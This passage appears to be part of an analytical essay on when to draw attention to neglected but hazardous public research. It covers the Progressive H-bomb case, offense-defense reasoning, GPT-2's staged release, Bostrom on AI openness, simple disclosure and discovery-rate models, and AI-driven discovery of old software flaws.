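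Warren also found that the article contained ideas that were not public, so the case is not a pure test of the compilation argument. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously restrict free speech, but a court could later correct that mistake, whereas nobody could undo the damage if the article helped cause a nuclear war.

The magazine asked Warren to reconsider in June. Its lawyers had learned that two government reports, which officials had declassified by mistake, had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. One of them revealed the three key ideas. In a second ruling, Warren held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain in the legal sense, and said he could not tell whether foreign scientists had read them. He also dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles as speculation, which is less useful to a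 weapons programme than the same statement from someone who knows.

However, while any visitor could read the reports, they were not secret by the definitions used here, only effectively unknown to most people who might have wanted them. A court may protect a document that has already been open to the public, but an observer deciding whether to draw attention to it has to estimate who has read it.

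The lawsuit itself drew attention to the subject by showing that the government took Morland's article seriously, and other writers began looking for the same ideas. On 16 September another Wisconsin newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed a letter about the bomb's design. Babcock and O'Toole (1979) reported in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* that the government abandoned the case the next day. No higher court ruled on the compilation argument. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the injunction remains one of very few that American courts have issued to stop a story.

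People still disagreed about what the article had revealed. It appeared that November, and independent experts argued that it contained no secret, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*. *At Last*, a student editorial in The Harvard Crimson, mocked the government for trying to suppress what was already in public libraries. Babcock and O'Toole's sources said officials suspected that scientists at government laboratories had helped the writers. If so, the writers had not relied only on open sources.

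No country is publicly known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, though a country that had used it would have little reason to say so. The injunction lasted almost six months, but the attempt to suppress the article gave it a far larger audience than the magazine could have.

### Who gains more from the knowledge

Both cases depended on what the other side would have known anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, take a more systematic approach to this question, comparing how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm (attackers) with how much it helps people trying to prevent it (defenders).

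How much a publication helps attackers depends on what they would learn without it, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another, and on whether they can absorb and apply what they read. Someone who never reads research papers gains little from one, and so does someone who lacks the equipment or tacit knowledge to use it.

The attackers who gain most are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on what the publication contains. A new scientific insight mainly helps skilled groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train one.

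Defenders also need to lack the knowledge and be able to absorb it. In addition, enough of them must work on the problem, an effective fix must exist, and the fix must spread at a reasonable cost. If no fix is possible, a warning gives them little to do. The answers vary widely between fields:

| Published knowledge | Is there a good fix? | How easily does it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Usually a patch within weeks | Quickly, often by automatic update |
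| A weakness in master-key locks | Only replacing the system | Slowly, one building at a time |
| Nuclear engineering in the 1960s | No adequate defence against the bomb | Shelters help a little, but building them doesn't require the research |
| Software that imitates a voice | People can stop trusting familiar voices | Slowly, because that trust is useful |

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote for researchers deciding whether to publish. Someone deciding whether to point out a published paper can use the same questions, but drawing attention to it will usually affect attackers and defenders less than publishing it did, because some of them have already read it.

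Shevlane and Dafoe exclude from the calculation the common excuse that someone else will publish the same result soon, so publishing it now makes little difference. If everyone reasons like this, the excuse justifies publishing anything. They suggest asking instead what decision one would want the whole field to adopt. This seems right for a norm, but anyone predicting the effect of a particular article still has to consider what others will say.

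### Why software is a doubtful model for AI

Debates about publishing AI research have drawn heavily on computer security, where researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw and publish it after the maker has had time to fix it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of fake news and other misuse, and released them in stages. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

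Two critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, Brown University master's students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built and released their own version to show that a malicious actor could do the same. Gokaslan pointed to computer security, where he said researchers often delay publication by only about a month. A University of Washington team built a model called Grover to write fake news, reasoning that defenders need to study what attackers might use.

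The comparison is weak because AI misuse can exploit social habits that no software update can remove. In one early case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice to trick a company into sending money, relying on people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Because AI imitates people, Shevlane and Dafoe expect misuse to target social arrangements more often than code. They tentatively conclude that publishing would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

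Software that detects AI output is one possible fix, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. The Grover team found that once a detector had removed the fakes it recognised, the rest were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them. Detecting an imitated voice might also require monitoring private calls.

Some AI flaws, however, do resemble software flaws. If someone finds a question that makes a hosted chatbot give dangerous answers, the company can change the service for every user at once. The defenders also include large technology companies, which may be better placed than most attackers to discover a problem. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though there had been only a few months to find any. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is about likely tendencies and does not rest on a count of attacks.

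Even for software, disclosure doesn't always work well, because a fix protects only the people who install it. Microsoft issued a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. A month later someone published code for exploiting the flaw, and in May the WannaCry attack spread through computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

### The case for openness

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave the wider benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and better science, out of their analysis, and acknowledge that these may outweigh a loss of security. A neglected paper on cheaper training could help hundreds of universities. If an observer keeps quiet about it because one criminal group might benefit, those universities go without that help, and nobody will notice. The observer can sometimes avoid this by telling the universities directly, but nobody can list everyone who would find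 a good use for a general method.

Drawing attention to a result also warns defenders. Attackers may have found the paper already, and a bank can't prepare for a kind of fraud it has never heard of. A private warning may alert them with less risk, provided the observer knows whom to warn. Small organisations are the easiest to miss, and they often have the weakest defences.

The observer may also have misjudged the danger, and publishing lets others find the mistake. A few outside experts can review the question confidentially, but people tend to consult experts who already agree with them.

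The physicist Kantrowitz (1989) argued more broadly in *The Weapon of Openness* that secrecy hampers progress in military technology by making it harder to try new ideas and remove errors. The worst errors are those he called "cherished", which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. Critics can attack such errors at meetings and in journals when science is open, but in a secret project whoever has more political power usually wins. Officials can also use secrecy to hide waste and advance their careers, and others copy them when they see that it works.

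Kantrowitz's best example was cryptography. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians because it might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that a few outsiders who could discover what other governments' secret agencies had missed might also discover what the NSA had missed. *Security Classification of Information*, a treatise on government secrecy, also warns that using secrecy to limit debate can undermine a government's credibility and efficiency.

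Kantrowitz gave few examples and no measurements. He accepted that secrecy can work for a short time, as in the Second World War, when new organisations had not yet learned to abuse it. But some secret agencies have done good technical work for decades. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key encryption in the early 1970s, several years before academics published it. This example still partly supports Kantrowitz, because GCHQ made little use of the invention, while the published version became a basis of internet security. Openness between rivals can also do harm. Aftergood (2006), in *The Limits of Transparency*, reports Kristin Lord's argument that information about a country's forces may reveal its weakness and encourage a stronger country to attack.

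His argument also applies more to institutions than to a single observer. If one person decides not to publicise a paper, it is still unclassified, and anyone can read and criticise it. The argument becomes relevant if a small group of experts routinely decides together which papers to leave obscure, because outsiders couldn't correct the group's judgment.

### Different kinds of openness about AI

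Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argues that openness about AI can mean several things, with different effects. He expects more openness to be mostly good in the short term, because more people can use existing methods at little cost. He worries most about the period just before someone builds AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same methods, no one has much of a lead. If making such a system safe takes six months after the rest is finished, a developer with a one-year lead can pause to do that work and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead would be overtaken if it paused.

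Openness has advantages in that period too. It makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and it lets outsiders look for safety problems the developers have overlooked. Bostrom thinks outsiders may help more with safety than with performance, because developers get plenty of feedback when a system performs badly but can more easily deceive themselves about its safety.

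His conclusions therefore depend on what people share:

| What people share | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Safety methods | Good, if sharing them reveals little else |
| Goals and how the organisation is run | Generally good |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, since it helps society prepare but may speed up a race |
| Scientific methods and code | Good in the near term, but may be harmful close to very advanced AI |

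A developer might try to get the advantages of both openness and secrecy by sharing methods now and stopping later. But Bostrom notes that a policy the developer can reverse does not commit it to sharing the benefits with anyone. Early sharing may do less harm because the methods would have spread by the critical period anyway. That reasoning was easier to apply in 2017, when very advanced AI seemed further away.

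Going by the table, an observer has more reason to draw attention to a paper on making models safer than to one on making them stronger. But one paper can do both. The paper on removing a safeguard is safety research because it shows that the safeguard is weak, but it also explains how to remove it.

### Four options

The observer can publish a full account, publish the finding without the dangerous details, brief defenders privately, or say nothing. Leaving out details works best when defenders need the conclusion but not the method. For example, a bank needs to know that a model can be retrained to help fraudsters, so that it stops assuming the model will refuse, but it doesn't need to know how the retraining is done. The details should still go to the developer of the next model, who needs them.

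Suppose 200 fraudsters could retrain the model and would gain from doing so. Of these, 120 already know the method and 80 do not. Twenty banks wrongly rely on the model's safeguard. The observer estimates how many banks and fraudsters would learn what they need from each option, as in these invented figures:

| Option | Banks informed | Fraudsters informed | Best if *b* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | Below 0.33*h* |
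| Brief the banks | 12 | 4 | 0.33*h* to 2.75*h* |
| Publish without the method or the paper's name | 16 | 15 | 2.75*h* to 12.5*h* |
| Publish in full | 18 | 40 | Above 12.5*h* |

Here *b* is the harm that one newly informed bank would prevent, and *h* is the harm that one newly informed fraudster would cause. The net benefit of an option is

(banks informed × *b*) − (fraudsters informed × *h*).

A full article reaches half of the 80 unaware fraudsters. A shorter article reaches the same 40, but only 15 of them go on to find the paper. A private briefing reaches four fraudsters on average, assuming a 10% chance that it leaks as widely as a full article. The briefing reaches only 12 banks because the observer may miss some.

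If *b* and *h* are about equal, briefing the banks is best. It has a net benefit of 8*h*, compared with *h* for the shorter article and a loss of 22*h* for the full one. The observer doesn't need precise values for *b* and *h*, because briefing the banks is still best even if *b* is half or double *h*.

The choice is much more sensitive to how many fraudsters already know. If 190 of the 200 know, "it is already public" is a good answer, because only 10 could learn anything new. Each figure in the third column then falls to an eighth of its value, and full publication becomes best once *b* exceeds about 1.6*h*.

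It may be better still to combine the options by briefing the banks now, giving them a date, and publishing the conclusion once they have strengthened their checks. Silence is easier to reverse than publication, because withdrawing an article doesn't make its conclusion secret again. But if fraudsters are already using the method, waiting gives them more time to use it, so an observer who stays silent needs to set a date for reviewing that decision.

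Other people may be deciding whether to publicise the same paper. Suppose publicising it would be harmful, and ten people each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it wouldn't. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 65%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the "unilateralist's curse". If others have kept quiet about the paper, the observer should find out why before publicising it. They may know something the observer doesn't, or they may not have noticed the paper.

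### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Computer security teams still mostly brief defenders first, but some now tell the public more at the start. In July 2025 Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, began a trial in which it names the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw to the maker. It holds back the technical details, normally for 90 days. The announcement helps other companies that use the product prepare for the fix. Attackers also learn which product has a flaw, though they still have to search the entire product to find it.

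Biologists have tried a similar approach. Researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software DNA suppliers use to check orders failed to recognise them. They told suppliers and officials privately and helped improve the software, although it still missed some designs. They published the finding in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after starting the project. An independent organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive details and decides who may see them. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this was a favourable case, because a partial fix existed and a fairly small number of suppliers could install it.

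Developers of open-weight models have to decide before release, since they can't recall copies. In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss. It had first retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology only slightly better than open models from other developers. OpenAI treated this as a reason to release the models. The comparison is sensible for one release, but if every developer allows a slight increase over the previous release, the increases add up. Shevlane and Dafoe meant their question about the whole field to identify this problem.

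Companies also withhold methods for commercial reasons, as with DeepMind's six-month embargo, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company is keeping a method private for safety or to protect its competitive position. Regulators have begun to require companies to disclose safety information, but not their methods. A California law in force since January 2026 makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks, but lets them remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the reports are exempt from public records requests.

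## Estimating how long a public result will stay unnoticed

An observer who stays silent about a public result, or briefs only a few people, is counting on others not to find it for a while. How long the result stays unnoticed depends on how many people are looking, how good their tools are and how much material they have to search, all of which AI is changing.

### Practical obscurity

Public information can be so hard to find that few people ever see it. American lawyers call the resulting protection "practical obscurity", a phrase the government used in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case.

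A CBS reporter and a press freedom group asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family, whose company a state commission had described as dominated by organised crime. The FBI released the records of three of the men after they died, but refused to release any record it had on the fourth, Charles Medico. Arrests and convictions are public events that courts usually document, so the press argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to protect.

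The Court disagreed, because the justices saw "a vast difference" between a computerised summary in one place and scattered files that someone could in principle have gathered by visiting courthouses and police stations across the country. They reasoned that nobody would have needed a freedom of information request to get Medico's history if it had really been freely available. They added that a computer keeps records of such events, most of which people would once have forgotten long before the person turned 80, when the FBI discarded its file.

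The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) told federal agencies to apply the same standard to other personal information with limited public availability. Paper court files were similarly protected because anyone who wanted one had to go to the courthouse and ask a clerk. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Records on the Internet* points out that putting records online changes this balance between access and privacy, even though the records were already public.

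Technical knowledge can be practically obscure for the same reasons. A method for removing a model's safeguard may be scattered across a dozen papers, and a single well-organised index could make the pieces easy to find in one place, as the FBI's computer did with arrest records.

The comparison has limits. Anyone looking for Medico's record knew whose name to ask for, while people who could use a neglected result may not know there is anything to look for. But they can sometimes rediscover the result by reasoning, without finding the document, which isn't possible with a record of an arrest. For example, a programmer can find a software flaw by studying the code.

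The government could also keep the FBI's summary closed because it held the only copy, whereas nobody controls every index of the scientific literature. Medico benefited if people forgot his past, but a forgotten software flaw leaves everyone who uses the program exposed. So although the Court's observation about the effort of searching applies to technical results, its conclusion that obscurity deserves legal protection doesn't.

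### A simple model of discovery

Suppose *n* people are searching independently, and each has a chance *p* of finding a result in any given year. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* years is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*nt*</sup>.

If 20 searchers each have a 1% chance per year of finding a result, there is about a 13% chance that none of them has found it after ten years. If a better tool raises each searcher's chance to 10% per year, the chance that the result is still unfound drops to about 12% after one year. The median time until someone finds it falls from about three and a half years to four months.

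The chance of finding the result can also change over time. After five years at 1%, the result has a 37% chance of remaining unfound. If searchers then get the better tool, one more year cuts this to about 4%.

The formula gives the time until the first of the people counted in *n* finds the result. An observer worried about fraudsters should count only the fraudsters who are looking and anyone likely to tell them. The first person to find the result may announce it or keep quiet, so the formula doesn't show when it will become widely known.

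Estimating *p* is the hard part, but a result's age helps, because easy results tend not to stay unfound for long. Suppose that half of all results have a 50% chance of being found each year, and the other half have a 5% chance. A new result then has a 27.5% chance of being found in its first year. If it is still unfound after ten years, it is almost certainly one of the hard ones, and its chance for the following year is only about 5%. This assumes that people keep searching in the same way, but a new tool may make a hard result easy to find.

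### When searchers share a tool or a fashion

The model also assumes that people succeed or fail independently. If all 20 people use the same search engine with the same query, they will all find the result or all miss it. If the engine has a 10% chance of finding the result that year, the result has a 90% chance of staying unfound, compared with 12% for independent searchers.

Fashions have a similar effect. Suppose a subject has an even chance of becoming popular this year, and each of the 20 searchers has a 19% chance of finding the result if the subject becomes popular and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Each person's average chance is still 10%, but the chance that nobody finds the result is about 42%.

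When searchers share tools or interests, a result will usually stay unnoticed longer than the formula predicts, but several people may then find it at almost the same time. Someone who found a result with a popular tool should therefore expect other users of the tool to find it too.

Repeated searches by one AI model are not independent either. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic lowered its count of software flaws reported by its models in November 2026 because many duplicated its other findings. Thousands of runs of one model therefore count as far fewer separate searchers.

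### Old flaws in public code

Software is a good way to test whether AI makes discovery easier. Anyone can read the source code of an open-source program, and its maintainers can confirm whether a reported flaw is real. An unnoticed security flaw in such a program is a kind of undiscovered public knowledge, because it can be deduced from code that is already public.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix important software first. Anthropic said that many of the flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years before its maintainers fixed it. Schneier on Security's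 *Mythos and Cybersecurity* also mentions a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program.

Anthropic's May update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. If a team finds ten times as many flaws in the same code and time, its chance of finding an average flaw has risen about tenfold, as in the example of the 20 searchers. However, these comparisons may partly reflect greater effort, and the update doesn't give the cost per flaw.

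There is less evidence about the cost of searching published papers. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that language models have made retrieval cheaper by orders of magnitude, but offers no measurements. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis, 2026) surveys 34 papers on AI literature search and screening. Of the 14 mainly about search or recommendation, only one had a dedicated analysis of running time and cost, and four did not formally test how well the system found papers. The Erdős findings are more convincing, since models located answers that specialists had missed for decades.

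### How many flaws people confirmed and fixed

Anthropic has also scanned open-source projects itself, using its models, and has published running totals. The May figures below come from its update and from a dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026). The November figures come from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
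| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and judged 6,009, or 94%, to be real. That figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms prioritized the flaws that looked most serious, so the rate may differ for the rest. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

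Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, but this means only that they replied. The number of patches is better evidence that they agreed, though that count may be slightly too low because some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

Some maintainers judged the findings less favourably. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a security flaw. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

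Garrity also found that, nearly five months into the project, Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

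Anthropic withholds details to give maintainers time to fix each flaw, but it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so outsiders can later check that the description hasn't changed. Outsiders can't use the fingerprint to confirm that a finding is real until Anthropic releases the details. But even the lower count of 202 fixed flaws, in 113 projects, is a large number for earlier readers of the code to have missed or left alone.

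Slow patching matters more as flaws become easier to find. If five criminal groups independently look for a flaw during the usual 90 days before publication, and each has a 1% chance a year of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds in that time is about 1%. If each group's annual chance rises to 10%, the combined chance is about 12%. Organisations can patch quickly when they control the code. Anthropic says that business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software.

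### Do many readers make bugs easy to find?

In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people test and develop a program, someone will soon understand each problem and see how to fix it. People have often used this claim to argue that open-source software is safer.

The OpenBSD flaw is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this claim. If 100 people had searched independently for 27 years, each with a 1% chance of finding the flaw each year, the chance that all of them would miss it was about one in 600 billion. Either far fewer people were looking, or each had a much smaller chance of finding it, or they all tended to overlook the same kind of mistake. Anyone may read the code, but most users never do, and many programmers read only the part they need to change.

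The flaw is also an extreme case, because Anthropic picked out the oldest of thousands. People may have found most other flaws of the same age long ago, and a list of flaws discovered in 2026 leaves those out, so it can't show how long a typical flaw goes undiscovered.

Raymond's claim holds up better if we count only people who search carefully with suitable methods. AI models seem to have greatly increased the amount of careful reading, and flaws that had survived for decades then turned up within months. His expectation that a fix would follow easily looks weaker. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow its reports because they couldn't keep up.

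### What works against faster discovery

Searchers also have more to search through. Scientific output grows by about 4% a year, doubling roughly every 17 years, but AI research is growing much faster. Lee cites figures from Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, showing that the machine-learning conference ICLR received about 7,000 submissions in 2024, 12,000 in 2025 and nearly 20,000 in 2026.

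Suppose 20 people each read 700 submissions chosen at random. In 2024 each person would have covered 10% of the total, leaving a 12% chance that nobody read a particular paper. In 2026 the same amount of reading would cover only 3.5%, and that chance would rise to about 49%. A tool that lets people screen three times as many papers would only offset the growth in submissions.

Many new papers also resemble existing ones. *More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) compared more than 26,000 papers from 2015 to 2025 with a fixed number of papers from the preceding five years, so that growth in the literature alone would not produce more matches. The share of text that closely resembled recent work in meaning stayed at about 0.43% until 2020, then rose to 1.34% in 2025. By then a quarter of papers contained at least one such passage. Pairs of passages expressing essentially the same idea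 rose from about 26 a year to 139.

Doron-Arad and Mossel detected a citation in only about 5% of the pairs of matching papers, so someone who finds a newer version of an idea often can't trace it back to the older one through the references. Repetition may still help a searcher who needs only the idea, because the idea is published in more places.

AI writing tools are a plausible cause of the increase, but the study doesn't establish this. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so the tools probably don't explain all of it. The evidence of machine-written text is more direct in peer review, which readers rely on to filter papers. Pangram Labs classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-written, according to Lee, though such detectors can be wrong. Lee also cites an estimate that the number of suspected articles from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce fake research,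 doubles every year and a half.

Experts still have to check what machines find. Between Garrity's count and early November, Anthropic's models found about 11,800 more possible flaws, while maintainers patched about 200 more. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its reporting. Volunteer maintainers also receive many poor AI-generated reports from other people, and must read each one to tell whether it is worthless. As with screening new papers, even a low error rate creates a lot of work when a machine produces tens of thousands of results.

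A flaw can therefore remain on a list for months after a model has found it. Garrity identified 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. A maintainer or another researcher had probably discovered some of these independently.

Search tools can also make obscure work harder to find. Adamidi and colleagues describe an astronomy tool that gives weight to citations and a medical one that ranks papers partly by citations and journal standing. Both signals help users avoid poor papers, but they also lower the ranking of uncited ones. In a 2025 study, Andres Algaba and colleagues asked language models to suggest references from memory for machine-learning papers. The models favoured highly cited work even more than human authors did. Tools that search a database may behave differently. An observer can test one by choosing little-cited papers that answer known questions and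 checking how often the tool finds them.

If most searchers use a tool with this bias, it can make them more likely to find famous papers and less likely to find an obscure one.

### When to revisit an estimate

Let *p* be the chance that any one searcher finds the result within a year. Because *p* is so uncertain, the observer should give a range. With 20 independent searchers, the chance that the result stays unfound for another year is 82% if *p* is 1% and 12% if *p* is 10%. The observer should record both values of *p*, who was counted as a searcher, what tools they were assumed to have, and the date of the estimate.

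A new search tool is the clearest reason to revise the estimate. The observer can test the tool by describing the problem without naming the answer. If it finds the result within an hour, the decades the result went unnoticed are weak evidence that it will stay unnoticed for another year. Someone who had estimated in March 2026 how long an old flaw in public code would stay hidden should have redone the estimate after Anthropic's announcement in April.

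A fall in cost can matter as much, even if the best tool has not improved. When only 50 organisations can use a model, outsiders may be no more likely to notice the result than before. Once a similar model is cheap and generally available, *n* may rise from 20 to 2,000. Anthropic wrote in May that models with similar skills would soon be more widely available, so an estimate that assumed restricted access needed an early review date.

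A related success shows people where to look. If someone finds a flaw in how one program reads a type of file, others will check other programs that read it. If an AI system connects two neglected papers in one field, researchers may try the same approach in another. In both cases, more people start searching, and those already searching become more likely to find the result.

Publicity can raise the number of searchers within hours, and the observer's own enquiries can also attract them. The effect may fade after a few weeks, as journalists and amateurs move on. An observer can therefore estimate the chance of discovery separately for those first few weeks and for the rest of the year. If 500 people each have a 0.5% chance of finding the result during the weeks of heavy attention, the chance that it stays unnoticed throughout them is about 8%.
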